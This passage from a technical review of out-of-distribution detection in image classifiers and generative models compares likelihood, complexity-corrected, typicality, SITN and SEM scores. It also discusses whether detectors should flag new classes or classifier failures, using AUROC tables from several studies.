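Here $V_c$ is the variance of the pixels in colour channel $c$, summed over all positions, $\alpha_c$ depends on the model's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent distribution. The three channel variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Because CIFAR-10 has the larger variance in every channel and the squared terms cannot be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights. SVHN's house numbers have about the same average colour as CIFAR-10's photographs but vary less around it, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution, where density is highest. Moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, as expected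 from this argument.

The formula leaves out the relation between neighbouring pixels, which matters a great deal. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tests one set of images that each have a single random colour, and another in which every pixel value is independent random noise. Any given pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets, so the $V_c$ are identical. After training on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, gave the plain images an average $\ell$ of −0.25 and the noise −8.22. PixelCNN++ is not a constant-volume flow, so this doesn't refute the formula for such flows, but it shows that the variance of single pixels can't explain differences in $\ell$ in general.

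### Likelihood and compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues propose complexity as the explanation. They estimate complexity by losslessly compressing the image and dividing the file size in bits by $d$, which gives $L(x)$, in the same units as $\ell(x)$. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size across twelve datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compression program. For models trained on pictures of clothing, it was between −0.75 and −0.78.

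Ranking images by file size also reproduces the reversal. Glow's likelihood ordered only 8.3% of CIFAR-10 and SVHN pairs correctly, and treating smaller files as more familiar ordered 7.7% correctly. A detector that instead flagged images with small files would therefore reach an AUROC of 92.3% on this widely used pair of datasets without learning anything about objects.

In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over increasingly large blocks, and the likelihood rose with block size. They attribute the rise to falling complexity, but averaging also lowers contrast. The average of a 32 × 32 block of independent values has a standard deviation 32 times smaller than that of a single value, so the simplest images were also close to mid-grey, which by the earlier argument also raises likelihood. The comparison of plain colours with noise is better evidence for the effect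 of complexity, because the variance of each pixel stays the same.

The high correlations are also partly due to the inclusion of such extreme images. Among ordinary photographs, a smaller file does not always mean a higher likelihood. Traffic signs have smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 64% of pairs, but Glow gave them a lower likelihood in about 61% of pairs. The model has evidently learned something about CIFAR-10 besides how well its images compress.

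To correct for complexity, Serrà and colleagues combine the two quantities. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, their score is

$$S(x) = \ell(x) + L(x)$$

A compression program can serve as a general-purpose image model that assigns the probability $2^{-dL(x)}$ to an image. The score then measures how much better the trained model predicts the image than this general model. The likelihoods in the table below are the averages for PixelCNN++, but the compressed sizes are invented for illustration.

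| Image | $\ell(x)$ | $L(x)$, illustrative | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain colour | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| House number | −1.19 | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | −2.21 | 4.50 | 2.29 |
| Random noise | −8.22 | 8.00 | −0.22 |

Likelihood alone ranks the plain image highest, and only the noise ranks below the photograph. After the correction, the photograph scores highest. The general model predicts the plain image just as well, so that image's high likelihood does not raise its corrected score. The noise has a very low likelihood, and the general model predicts it at least as well.

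With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for SVHN from 8.3% to between 78.7% and 97.4%, depending on the compression program. It helped much less when the new images were photographs similar to the training data. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow but only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. A perfect score is impossible here because some CIFAR-100 classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Still, the PixelCNN++ result is barely above chance, which suggests that the score corrected for complexity is a poor measure of whether the object is new.

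### Typicality as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that high density is the wrong test for whether an image is in-distribution. In a standard Gaussian with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall there. The volume at a given distance from the centre grows so fast with the distance that nearly all samples lie in a thin shell. For $d$ dimensions, the shell's radius is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55.4 when $d$ is 3,072, and the density at the centre is then about $2^{2200}$ times the density in the shell. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers are like points near the centre. In support, it points out that such a model never generates images that look like house numbers, despite their high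 likelihood.

Their test therefore flags images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single image, the score is

$$S(x) = -\left|\log p(x) - m\right|$$

where $m$ is the average log-likelihood of the training images. For a batch, the average log-likelihood of the batch replaces $\log p(x)$. Using Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues flagged 42% of SVHN batches with two images and all batches with ten, while flagging only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

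The test fails when new images have likelihoods similar to those of the training images. It failed on CIFAR-10 photographs with a Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. It also failed with a PixelCNN trained on clothing, flagging only 1% of 25-image batches of letters. No rule based on likelihood alone can fix this, because the likelihoods of the new and training images have nearly the same distribution.

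Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested both corrections on single images with a newer type of flow. All images were 32 pixels wide. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Training data | New images | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6 | 61.5 | 42.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
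| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 22.4 | 68.8 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9 | 7.7 | 65.6 |

Both corrections fix the original failure, but the complexity correction makes four of the other five results worse, and the typicality correction lowers four slightly or moderately. The complexity correction gives an image exactly one bit of credit for each bit of its compressed file size. If a flow outperforms the compression program by a wider margin on detailed photographs than on simple images, detailed photographs from outside the training data will get too much credit. That could explain the result for CIFAR-10 under the CelebA model, but not the one for house numbers, whose files are small.

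### Why simple images end up in dense regions

The correlation with file size does not explain how a flow comes to favour simple images. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, propose that a flow places simple images in the densest part of its latent space. Their hypothesis takes the form of an inequality:

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{K^2}\left(1-P_\epsilon(z)\right) \le C\, e^{L(x)}$$

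Here $P_\epsilon(z)$ is the probability that a latent point falls within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $z$, $K$ is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances near $x$, and $C$ is a constant. For a simple image, the right-hand side is small, so the left-hand side must be small too, which requires a large $P_\epsilon(z)$, a large $K$, or both. Either can raise the likelihood, because a large $P_\epsilon(z)$ means that $z$ lies where the latent density is high, and a large $K$ allows the volume term to be large.

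A large $K$ alone could satisfy the inequality, so simple images need not lie closer to the centre. The experiments are stronger evidence that they do. Osada and colleagues smoothed CIFAR-10 photographs or added noise to them, and found that simpler images had shorter latent vectors in all five types of flow they tested. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term also rose as the images became simpler.

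This account also covers the failure of a typicality test that checks whether the latent vector has a length near 55.4. The test reached an AUROC of only 47.9% for SVHN, because house numbers have about the same latent length as CIFAR-10 photographs. Osada and colleagues believe that house numbers would lie outside the shell if they were more complex, but that their simplicity happens to pull them back onto it. This part of the hypothesis is hard to check because nobody can observe where they would lie without that pull.

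As a remedy, Osada and colleagues fit a simple statistical model to pairs of complexity, measured by file size, and latent density, to learn which combinations are normal for the training data. With one of the flows, trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC exceeded 90% on every new dataset, including SVHN and CelebA. But blur and noise change file size, so a detector that takes file size as an input will respond to them by design.

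### A detector based on goodness of fit

Bomatter and colleagues' detector, SITN, tests a flow's latent numbers instead of using the likelihood. A well-trained flow should turn a familiar image into latent numbers that look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian, which can be tested on a single image. SITN does this with two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted latent numbers with the Gaussian, so it responds to a wrong mean, spread or shape. The second statistic is the standard deviation of the latent numbers' power across frequencies, divided by the mean power. It is about 1 for independent noise and higher for repeating patterns. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among familiar images and flags the image if the more extreme rank is too high.

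When trained on CIFAR-10, SITN reached 94.6% on SVHN and 67.1% on CelebA, and it exceeded 90% on the other four pairs in the table above. Bomatter and colleagues also plotted each detector's score against compressed file size for CIFAR-10 images alone, which avoids the extreme images behind some of the earlier correlations. The likelihood, typicality and DoSE scores still depended strongly on file size. DoSE checks whether the likelihood and its two parts have common values. SITN showed no such dependence overall, but its Anderson–Darling statistic wrongly flagged some simple CIFAR-10 photographs, those with large plain backgrounds, as too unusual, because the flow left visible traces of the backgrounds in the latent numbers.

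Bomatter and colleagues then treated corrupted CIFAR-10 images as OOD and clean ones as in-distribution, so an AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to score corrupted images as more in-distribution than clean ones.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Gaussian blur | 20 | 68 | 82 | 75 |
| Lower contrast | 19 | 69 | 70 | 60 |
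| Fog | 33 | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| JPEG compression | 45 | 44 | 65 | 97 |
| Average of 19 types | 59 | 69 | 78 | 85 |

Likelihood averages only 59% across corruptions because it separates noisy images perfectly but usually rates blurred and low-contrast images as more likely than clean ones. Typicality and DoSE correct this reversal because they also flag images that are too likely. Of SITN's two statistics, the Anderson–Darling statistic is better at detecting brightness changes, and the frequency statistic is better at detecting motion blur and pixelation.

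### The same corruption can raise one score and lower another

Likelihood models score blurred images as more in-distribution and noisy images as less so. In the untrained classifiers described earlier, these effects were reversed. Both scores depend on fine detail, but for different reasons. Unpredictable detail takes more bits to encode under a likelihood model, so it lowers the likelihood. In an untrained classifier, detail probably strengthens the filter responses and therefore the logits.

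Reliance on low-level statistics can therefore bias detectors in opposite directions. A detector that responds to sharpness may flag too many blurred images, or it may accept blurred images that it should flag. Measuring only the strength of the response, and not its direction, can hide which error the detector makes.

### How much carries over to ImageNet classifiers?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images 32 pixels wide. Osada and colleagues tested ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels and reported an AUROC at or near 100%, but their out-of-distribution images were all blocks of averaged noise. They acknowledge that they studied differences between datasets, not the detection of new kinds of object. The mechanism is also unlikely to transfer directly to classifiers, because they are trained to separate classes rather than predict pixels, which gives smooth images no built-in advantage.

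The warning about test sets does apply to ImageNet detectors, which also receive resized images from sources with different original sizes. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which a generative detector separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 99.9% when the experimenters enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, but only 50.2% when they shrank the larger ones instead. Reporting the AUROC of compressed file size alongside each detector's AUROC would show how well a program could do on a benchmark without recognising anything in the images.

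The Mahalanobis score provides a closer counterpart to typicality in classifiers. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to the log-density of a Gaussian fitted to the features, so it is also highest where clean images almost never lie, in this case at the class average. In the earlier example with 2,048 Gaussian features, the squared distance of a clean image from its class average is about 2,048. If a corruption moved the features 30% of the way towards the class average, the squared distance would fall to about 1,004, some 16 standard deviations below normal, and the detector would rate the image as extremely familiar. On average, however, the corruptions in ImageNet-C lowered the Mahalanobis score in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so in those networks most corrupted images moved away from the class averages.

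## Is a detector wrong to flag a corrupted image of a known class?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should find new classes or catch the classifier's errors, and the answer determines whether it is wrong to flag a blurred image of a dog.

### Four definitions of the target

Yang, Zhou and Liu base their full-spectrum evaluation on the idea that a blurred dog is still a dog, so the classifier should label it as one and the detector should accept it. On this view, a detector that rejects foggy photos or paintings of dogs stops the classifier from using its ability to generalise.

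An older practice counts all covariate shift as OOD. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, give *Generalized ODIN* (2020) as an example. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* keeps the idea but treats detecting covariate shift as a separate task from detecting new classes. It gives the example of a car's vision system trained to recognise cars by day. One detector should flag a bicycle if bicycles are new to the system, and another should flag that it is night, because the system will probably do worse then, even on cars.

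In failure detection, the detector's job is to flag inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that for most applications it is unrealistic to expect failures only from new classes and not from altered images of known ones. In their view, a robust classifier prevents some failures, and the detector should catch the rest, whatever their cause. Yang and colleagues count *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023), by Guérin and colleagues, as taking the same position.

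Averly and Chao turn this into a definition that depends on the model. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true class $y$, the detector's correct output is

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

Images of new classes always get −1, since none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. An image of a known class, even a clean photograph, gets +1 if the classifier classifies it correctly and −1 if it doesn't, so the label for a painted dog can depend on which classifier is used. Averly and Chao point out that two of the other definitions are special cases. Full-spectrum evaluation gives the same labels if the classifier correctly classifies every image of a known class, clean or altered. Counting all covariate shift as OOD gives the same labels if the classifier correctly classifies every clean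 image and misclassifies every altered one.

Neither assumption holds for real classifiers. Averly and Chao compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. The table shows the share of images each classifier labels correctly and the share MSP accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of clean images. ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier mislabelled them.

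| Dataset | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

The ordinary network classifies 36% of the renditions in ImageNet-R correctly, and CLIP classifies 61% correctly. A detector that rejected every rendition would discard these correct answers. One that accepted every rendition would let through wrong answers for 64% of the images with the ordinary network and 39% with CLIP. With the ordinary network, MSP accepts 71.6% of the renditions, but the network classifies only 36.2% correctly, so at least 35% of all renditions are accepted with a wrong answer. MSP therefore flags too many renditions by the full-spectrum standard and too few by the standard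 of failure detection.

### The same flags under each definition

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 550 of 1,000 corrupted images of known classes, and a detector flags 600 of the 1,000, including 450 of the misclassified ones.

| Definition | Right flags | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-class detection, full-spectrum | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| All covariate shift is OOD | 600 | 0 | 400 |
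| Failure detection, model-specific | 450 | 150 | 100 |

Under failure detection, 75% of the flags are right and the detector catches 82% of the errors. Flagging 600 images at random would catch about 330 errors, so 55% of the flags would be right and 60% of the errors would be caught. The classifier labels 75% of the 400 accepted images correctly, compared with 45% of all the images. However, the detector also flags 150 images that the classifier labels correctly, a third of all its correct answers.

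Suppose a more robust classifier gets only 200 of these images wrong, while the detector, which runs on a separate network, still flags the same 600. At most a third of the flags can now be right, even though the images and their detector scores haven't changed. A post-hoc detector's scores would change with the classifier, but they wouldn't necessarily improve as much as its accuracy.

### How well do detectors catch a classifier's mistakes?

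Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison of nine detectors, this time testing how well they detect the classifier's failures. A detector should give high scores to correctly classified images of known classes, and low scores to misclassified ones and to every image in ImageNet-OOD. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the same 13 networks as before.

| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Clean ImageNet-1K |
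|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-logit | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 75.5 | 66.4 | 70.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-cosine | 73.5 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 67.7 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 60.2 | 47.9 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.1 | 58.4 | 51.0 | 65.9 |
| KNN | 51.9 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 55.0 |

MSP scores best in every column. It was below chance on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch when the target was new classes, and changing only the target raises it to about 76%. KNN stays close to chance.

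These figures mix two tasks, because the failures include both misclassified renditions and photographs of new objects. If the ImageNet-R test used both datasets in full, it contained 30,000 renditions and 31,807 new-class images. With a classifier that gets 36% of the renditions right, like Averly and Chao's ResNet-50, new-class images make up about 62% of the failures. MSP's result is then a weighted average:

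$$76.1 \approx 0.62\,A_{\text{new}} + 0.38\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{new}}$ is the AUROC for correctly classified renditions against new-class images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC for correctly classified renditions against misclassified ones. Even if $A_{\text{wrong}}$ were 100%, $A_{\text{new}}$ would have to be about 62%. MSP therefore tends to score a painting that the classifier classifies correctly above a photograph of an object from a new class. Since all renditions together average 48.0% against new-class images, the misclassified ones must average about 40% or less. MSP's below-chance result thus comes from the misclassified renditions.

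The same calculation gives a worse result for KNN. If KNN ranks correctly classified renditions at least as high as misclassified ones, its $A_{\text{new}}$ is at most about 54%, so it scores recognised paintings hardly better than new objects. Both estimates combine averages over 13 networks with the accuracy of a single network, but any accuracy between 25% and 50% leads to the same conclusions.

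The test is somewhat unfair to detectors that respond strongly to appearance, because the known-class images are altered and the new-class images are clean. Averly and Chao avoid this by comparing right with wrong answers inside each altered dataset. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, then compute the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted images that the classifier gets right) and recall $R$ (the share of right answers accepted):

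$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

MSP generally had the best F1 score here too, ahead of max-logit, energy, GradNorm and ViM. Averly and Chao think this makes sense because training optimises the softmax probabilities to avoid misclassification. They found that the hardest images to tell apart are altered ones the classifier gets right and clean ones it gets wrong, and that MSP separates these much better than energy does.

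They also report that F1 rises with the classifier's accuracy on altered images, and infer that better generalisation makes errors easier to detect. Part of that rise comes from how F1 is calculated. A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the accuracy $a$, so its F1 score is $2a/(1+a)$. On ImageNet-R, such a detector would score 0.53 with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.75 with CLIP's. Their results on clean images are better evidence because they measure the share of wrong answers accepted, which doesn't depend on accuracy in this way. That share generally fell as classifiers became more accurate. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included heavier augmentation and softened labels. It was more accurate than many other models, but its mistakes were harder to catch.

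### Why max-logit gains on one target and loses on the other

On clean ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD, max-logit is 0.7 points better than MSP at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. This is puzzling at first because new-class images should score low under both definitions.

Yang and colleagues explained max-logit's small advantage over MSP at new-class detection by ranking all the images under each detector and comparing the ranks in three groups. The new-class images had nearly identical ranks under both detectors. MSP ranked the correctly classified known images slightly higher, and max-logit ranked the misclassified known images higher, so its advantage comes from the known images that the classifier gets wrong.

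An example with ten images shows how this can happen. R marks a known-class image that the classifier gets right, W marks a known-class image that it gets wrong, and N marks a new-class image. The images are listed from the lowest score to the highest.

| Order of scores | New-class AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| W N W N R R R R R R | 13/16 = 81% | 24/24 = 100% |
| N N R W R W R R R R | 16/16 = 100% | 21/24 = 88% |

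In both orders, every R outscores every N, so both detectors tell new objects from recognised ones equally well. Moving the two W images up improves new-class detection because they belong to known classes. It harms failure detection because these misclassified images now outscore some R images.

A likely reason for the difference is that a dog of uncertain breed gets a low MSP but can still have a high largest logit, which is what motivated max-logit. Such a dog belongs to a known class, but the classifier is more likely to name the wrong breed. Yang and colleagues ran this analysis only on clean images, so it may not explain all of max-logit's larger deficit of 7.2 points on ImageNet-R.

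### Outlier-aware accuracy

AUROC against clean images shows how well a detector notices a shift, but ignores whether the classifier copes with it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes outlier-aware accuracy (OAA) to combine the two. At a given threshold,

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{n_{\text{accepted, right}} + n_{\text{flagged, wrong}}}{n}$$

The first count covers accepted images that the classifier labels correctly. The second covers flagged OOD images that the classifier labels incorrectly, where "OOD" includes altered images of known classes. In the example with 1,000 corrupted images, OAA is (300 + 450) / 1,000 = 75%. Flagging nothing would give 45%, and flagging everything 55%. By the paper's wording, flagging a clean but misclassified image does not count toward OAA, which makes OAA stricter than failure detection.

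The paper's results for a ResNet-50 with standard training show how much detecting a shift can differ from handling it well. The middle columns give AUROC (%) for distinguishing altered images from clean ones, and the last column gives OAA averaged over all thresholds.

| Detector | ImageNet-C against clean | ImageNet-R against clean | Mean OAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63 | 80.53 | 0.661 |
| Max-logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 0.658 |
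| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 0.655 |

Energy is 6.5 points better than MSP at detecting renditions, but its mean OAA is 0.006 lower. That difference is too small to be strong evidence alone, though it is consistent with the failure-detection results. Averaging over all thresholds also shrinks the differences between detectors, because OAA equals the classifier's accuracy for every detector when the threshold is low enough to accept all images. Comparing detectors at the threshold where each reaches its highest OAA would be more informative.

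### The objection that these detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that a classifier trained only on known classes can support OOD detection. Such a classifier is trained to tell those classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes them from anything else. When they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

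One criticism of logit scores is that they conflate uncertainty about which known class an image shows with uncertainty about whether it shows any of them. Many clean ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is defensible. Classifiers are less certain about these photographs, and logit scores separate them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

This argument is a stronger objection to new-class detection than to failure detection. Uncertainty about the label is close to what a failure detector needs to measure, because a classifier that gives two labels similar scores is more likely to pick the wrong one. That helps to explain why MSP does well in the failure tests. But part of the criticism applies to failure detection too, because neither the features nor the logits would reveal that the network had confidently classified a dog as a cat. Li and colleagues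 found that, across 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, logit scores accepted an average of more than 60% of new-class images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

To estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both known and new classes. Even with features from a very large network, DINOv2's ViT-G/14, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. A non-linear classifier or more training examples might separate the groups better, so calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong. Still, a detector that never sees the new classes is unlikely to do better than one trained on them.

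They argue that designers should choose between generalising to altered images and detecting them. Networks are built, and their training data augmented, to keep predictions the same when a familiar object looks different, so those predictions are poorly suited to signalling a change of appearance. This is a good argument against counting all covariate shift as OOD. It is a weak one against failure detection, where the detector needs to react only when the altered appearance has changed the prediction and made it wrong.

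Li and colleagues conclude that new methods should estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of OOD images among those the system receives. The formula needs a distribution for OOD images, and someone has to decide whether it includes blurred dogs. If it does, a blurred dog gets high odds of being OOD. If blurred dogs belong to the in-distribution data instead, the odds are low. The formula therefore can't settle the dispute, though it does force a designer to state the target.

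### Models without a fixed list of classes

New-class detection is harder to define for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue that these models have no closed list of training classes, so nobody can check whether an object is new to them. *OODBench* also notes that recent research has moved from new-class detection towards failure detection.

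Lin and colleagues count an image as OOD if training did not teach the model enough about what it shows. This includes objects that have little to do with the main scene and familiar objects in an unusual or degraded form, so a distorted dog can be OOD even though every such model has seen dogs. To find these cases, they use several models that compare images with text to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. The hard set has about 18,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that all these models treat as OOD, and the easier set has about 22,000 about objects on which the models disagree.

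They tested ten vision-language models, and all types still performed notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Some of that drop comes from the method, which selects objects that related models already match poorly with their names. The definition is also less specific than Averly and Chao's, because it labels an object as OOD for every model, including those that recognise it.

### When does sensitivity to appearance help?

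A detector that responds to appearance can catch errors without using the classifier's answers, provided that the classifier makes more errors on altered images. Suppose a system receives 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted images of known classes, and the classifier gets 200 of the clean and 600 of the corrupted ones wrong. A detector that flags every corrupted image and no clean ones catches 75% of the errors, and 60% of the images it flags are misclassified. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for failure detection is 71%. Among the corrupted images alone, its AUROC is 50%, because it gives them all the same score.

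With a more robust classifier that gets 200 images wrong in each group, the same detector flags half of the images and catches half of the errors, which is no better than chance. Only 20% of the images it flags are now misclassified. Sensitivity to appearance therefore helps detect failures only when the classifier makes more errors on images that look different, and this benefit can disappear when the classifier improves.

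The detector's scores also have to track the classifier's errors across different kinds of alteration. A detector produces false alarms if it reacts strongly to a colour change that the classifier handles well, and misses errors if it barely reacts to a blur that makes the classifier fail. To check this, one could plot each detector's average drop in score against the classifier's rise in error rate for every corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C. Comparing the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images within each condition would show whether the scores also separate individual errors from correct answers, for example among equally blurred dogs.

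## What makes detectors less sensitive to appearance, and at what cost?

A detector built to find new classes should accept a blurred or painted image of a known class, such as a dog, and still flag a new class, such as a teapot. Insensitivity to appearance is not enough on its own, because a detector that gave random scores would also treat clear and blurred dogs alike. A remedy is useful only if it raises the AUROC for separating altered known-class images from new classes, and its drawbacks include any drop in performance on clean images.

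### Training on altered images

One remedy is to change the classifier's training images and keep the detector the same. AugMix applies several short chains of random operations, such as rotation and colour reduction, to each photograph, then blends the results with one another and with the original. The label stays the same, and an extra loss term penalises the network for making different predictions on versions of the same photograph.

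Zhang and colleagues tested six augmentation methods in their full-spectrum evaluation on ImageNet-1K, four of which appear in the table. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights, StyleAugment repaints them in the style of artworks, and PixMix blends them with fractals and similar patterns. Each pair of numbers gives the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, and accuracy is measured on clean and shifted images together.

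| Training | MSP | GradNorm | SHE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8 / 72.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 | 61.2 / 83.0 | 54.4% |
| AugMix | 63.1 / 74.6 | 67.1 / 81.3 | 69.7 / 83.1 | 57.5% |
| DeepAugment | 63.5 / 75.4 | 65.7 / 76.3 | 68.3 / 78.9 | 57.8% |
| StyleAugment | 62.1 / 74.4 | 65.3 / 81.6 | 66.6 / 82.6 | 55.4% |
| PixMix | 62.5 / 73.5 | 61.1 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 77.0 | 57.3% |

AugMix with SHE gives the best near-OOD result, 69.66% compared with 61.21% after ordinary training. The far-OOD result hardly changes, from 83.04% to 83.06%.

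The earlier formula for pooled AUROC shows how much of the near-OOD gain comes from the shifted images. For MSP, AugMix raises the AUROC on clean images from 76.0% to 77.5%, so the AUROC on shifted images must rise from 47.1% to about 50.2%. MSP therefore remains near chance at separating shifted images of known classes from new objects. For SHE, the result depends on how much AugMix improves the clean AUROC. If that stayed at 73.8%, the AUROC on shifted images would rise from 49.9% to 66.0%. If it rose to 82.2%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues recorded for any method, the AUROC on shifted images would rise to only 58.4%. Either would be a real improvement, but well short of reliable detection.

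Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes the network rely more on features tied to the object and less on incidental ones, such as high-frequency patterns that happen to occur with a class. New objects that share those patterns would then activate the network less. This explanation fits the near-OOD gains, but if it were right, we would also expect gains on far-OOD sets, where GradNorm loses up to 13.5 points. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open.

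A possible reason is that unusual appearance helps detectors on far-OOD sets such as Textures, and some augmentations remove this cue. A network trained to classify a dog blended with a fractal as a dog may then score textures as less unusual. Results on clean images give this some support. With ASH, PixMix lowers far-OOD AUROC from 95.7% to 92.2%, while AugMix, which adds no outside patterns, raises it slightly to 96.1%.

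AugMix has few drawbacks apart from the retraining, and it raises accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 77.6%, while StyleAugment lowers it to 74.7%. Strong corruption can still hurt a detector whose network was trained with augmentation. In the tests that corrupted both known and new classes, MSP lost almost 14 points on CIFAR-100 even though the network had been trained with AugMix.

### Discounting style in the score

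Another approach keeps the classifier's sensitivity to appearance but tries to cancel it in the score. Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed SEM, a "semantics score", together with full-spectrum evaluation. It assumes that an image's final features $x$ combine a semantic part $x_s$ and a non-semantic part $x_n$ that are statistically independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Dividing out the non-semantic part gives the score:

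$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)} = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

To estimate $p(x)$, the method reduces the final features to at most 50 dimensions and fits a mixture of Gaussians with one component per class. To estimate $p(x_n)$, it records the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel and fits a mixture with three components. Brief fine-tuning then clusters the first-layer statistics of training images more tightly and moves the statistics of artificial blends of two images away from them.

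The numbers below are invented to show how the subtraction works for a classifier of handwritten digits.

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the training style | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Digit in a new style | −45 | −35 | −10 |
| Letter in the training style | −40 | −10 | −30 |
| Colour photograph of bark | −90 | −80 | −10 |

The digit in a new style ranks below the letter when scored by $\log p(x)$ alone. SEM corrects this because most of what makes the digit unusual also appears in the first-layer statistics, whose contribution SEM subtracts. But the photograph of bark has such an unusual style that the same subtraction cancels nearly all the evidence that it is out-of-distribution.

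Yang, Zhou and Liu tested SEM on three full-spectrum benchmarks. In the digits benchmark, the classifier trains on handwritten digits from MNIST, and the altered images are house numbers and digits from postal mail. In the objects benchmark, it trains on CIFAR-10, and the altered images are corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The third benchmark uses chest X-rays, and the altered images come from other hospitals. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in per cent.

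| Benchmark | MSP | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36.1 / 54.9 | 69.8 / 67.5 | 88.5 / 69.7 |
| Objects | 71.6 / 72.3 | 72.5 / 74.4 | 75.7 / 78.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 21.7 / 29.7 | 80.0 / 82.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 |

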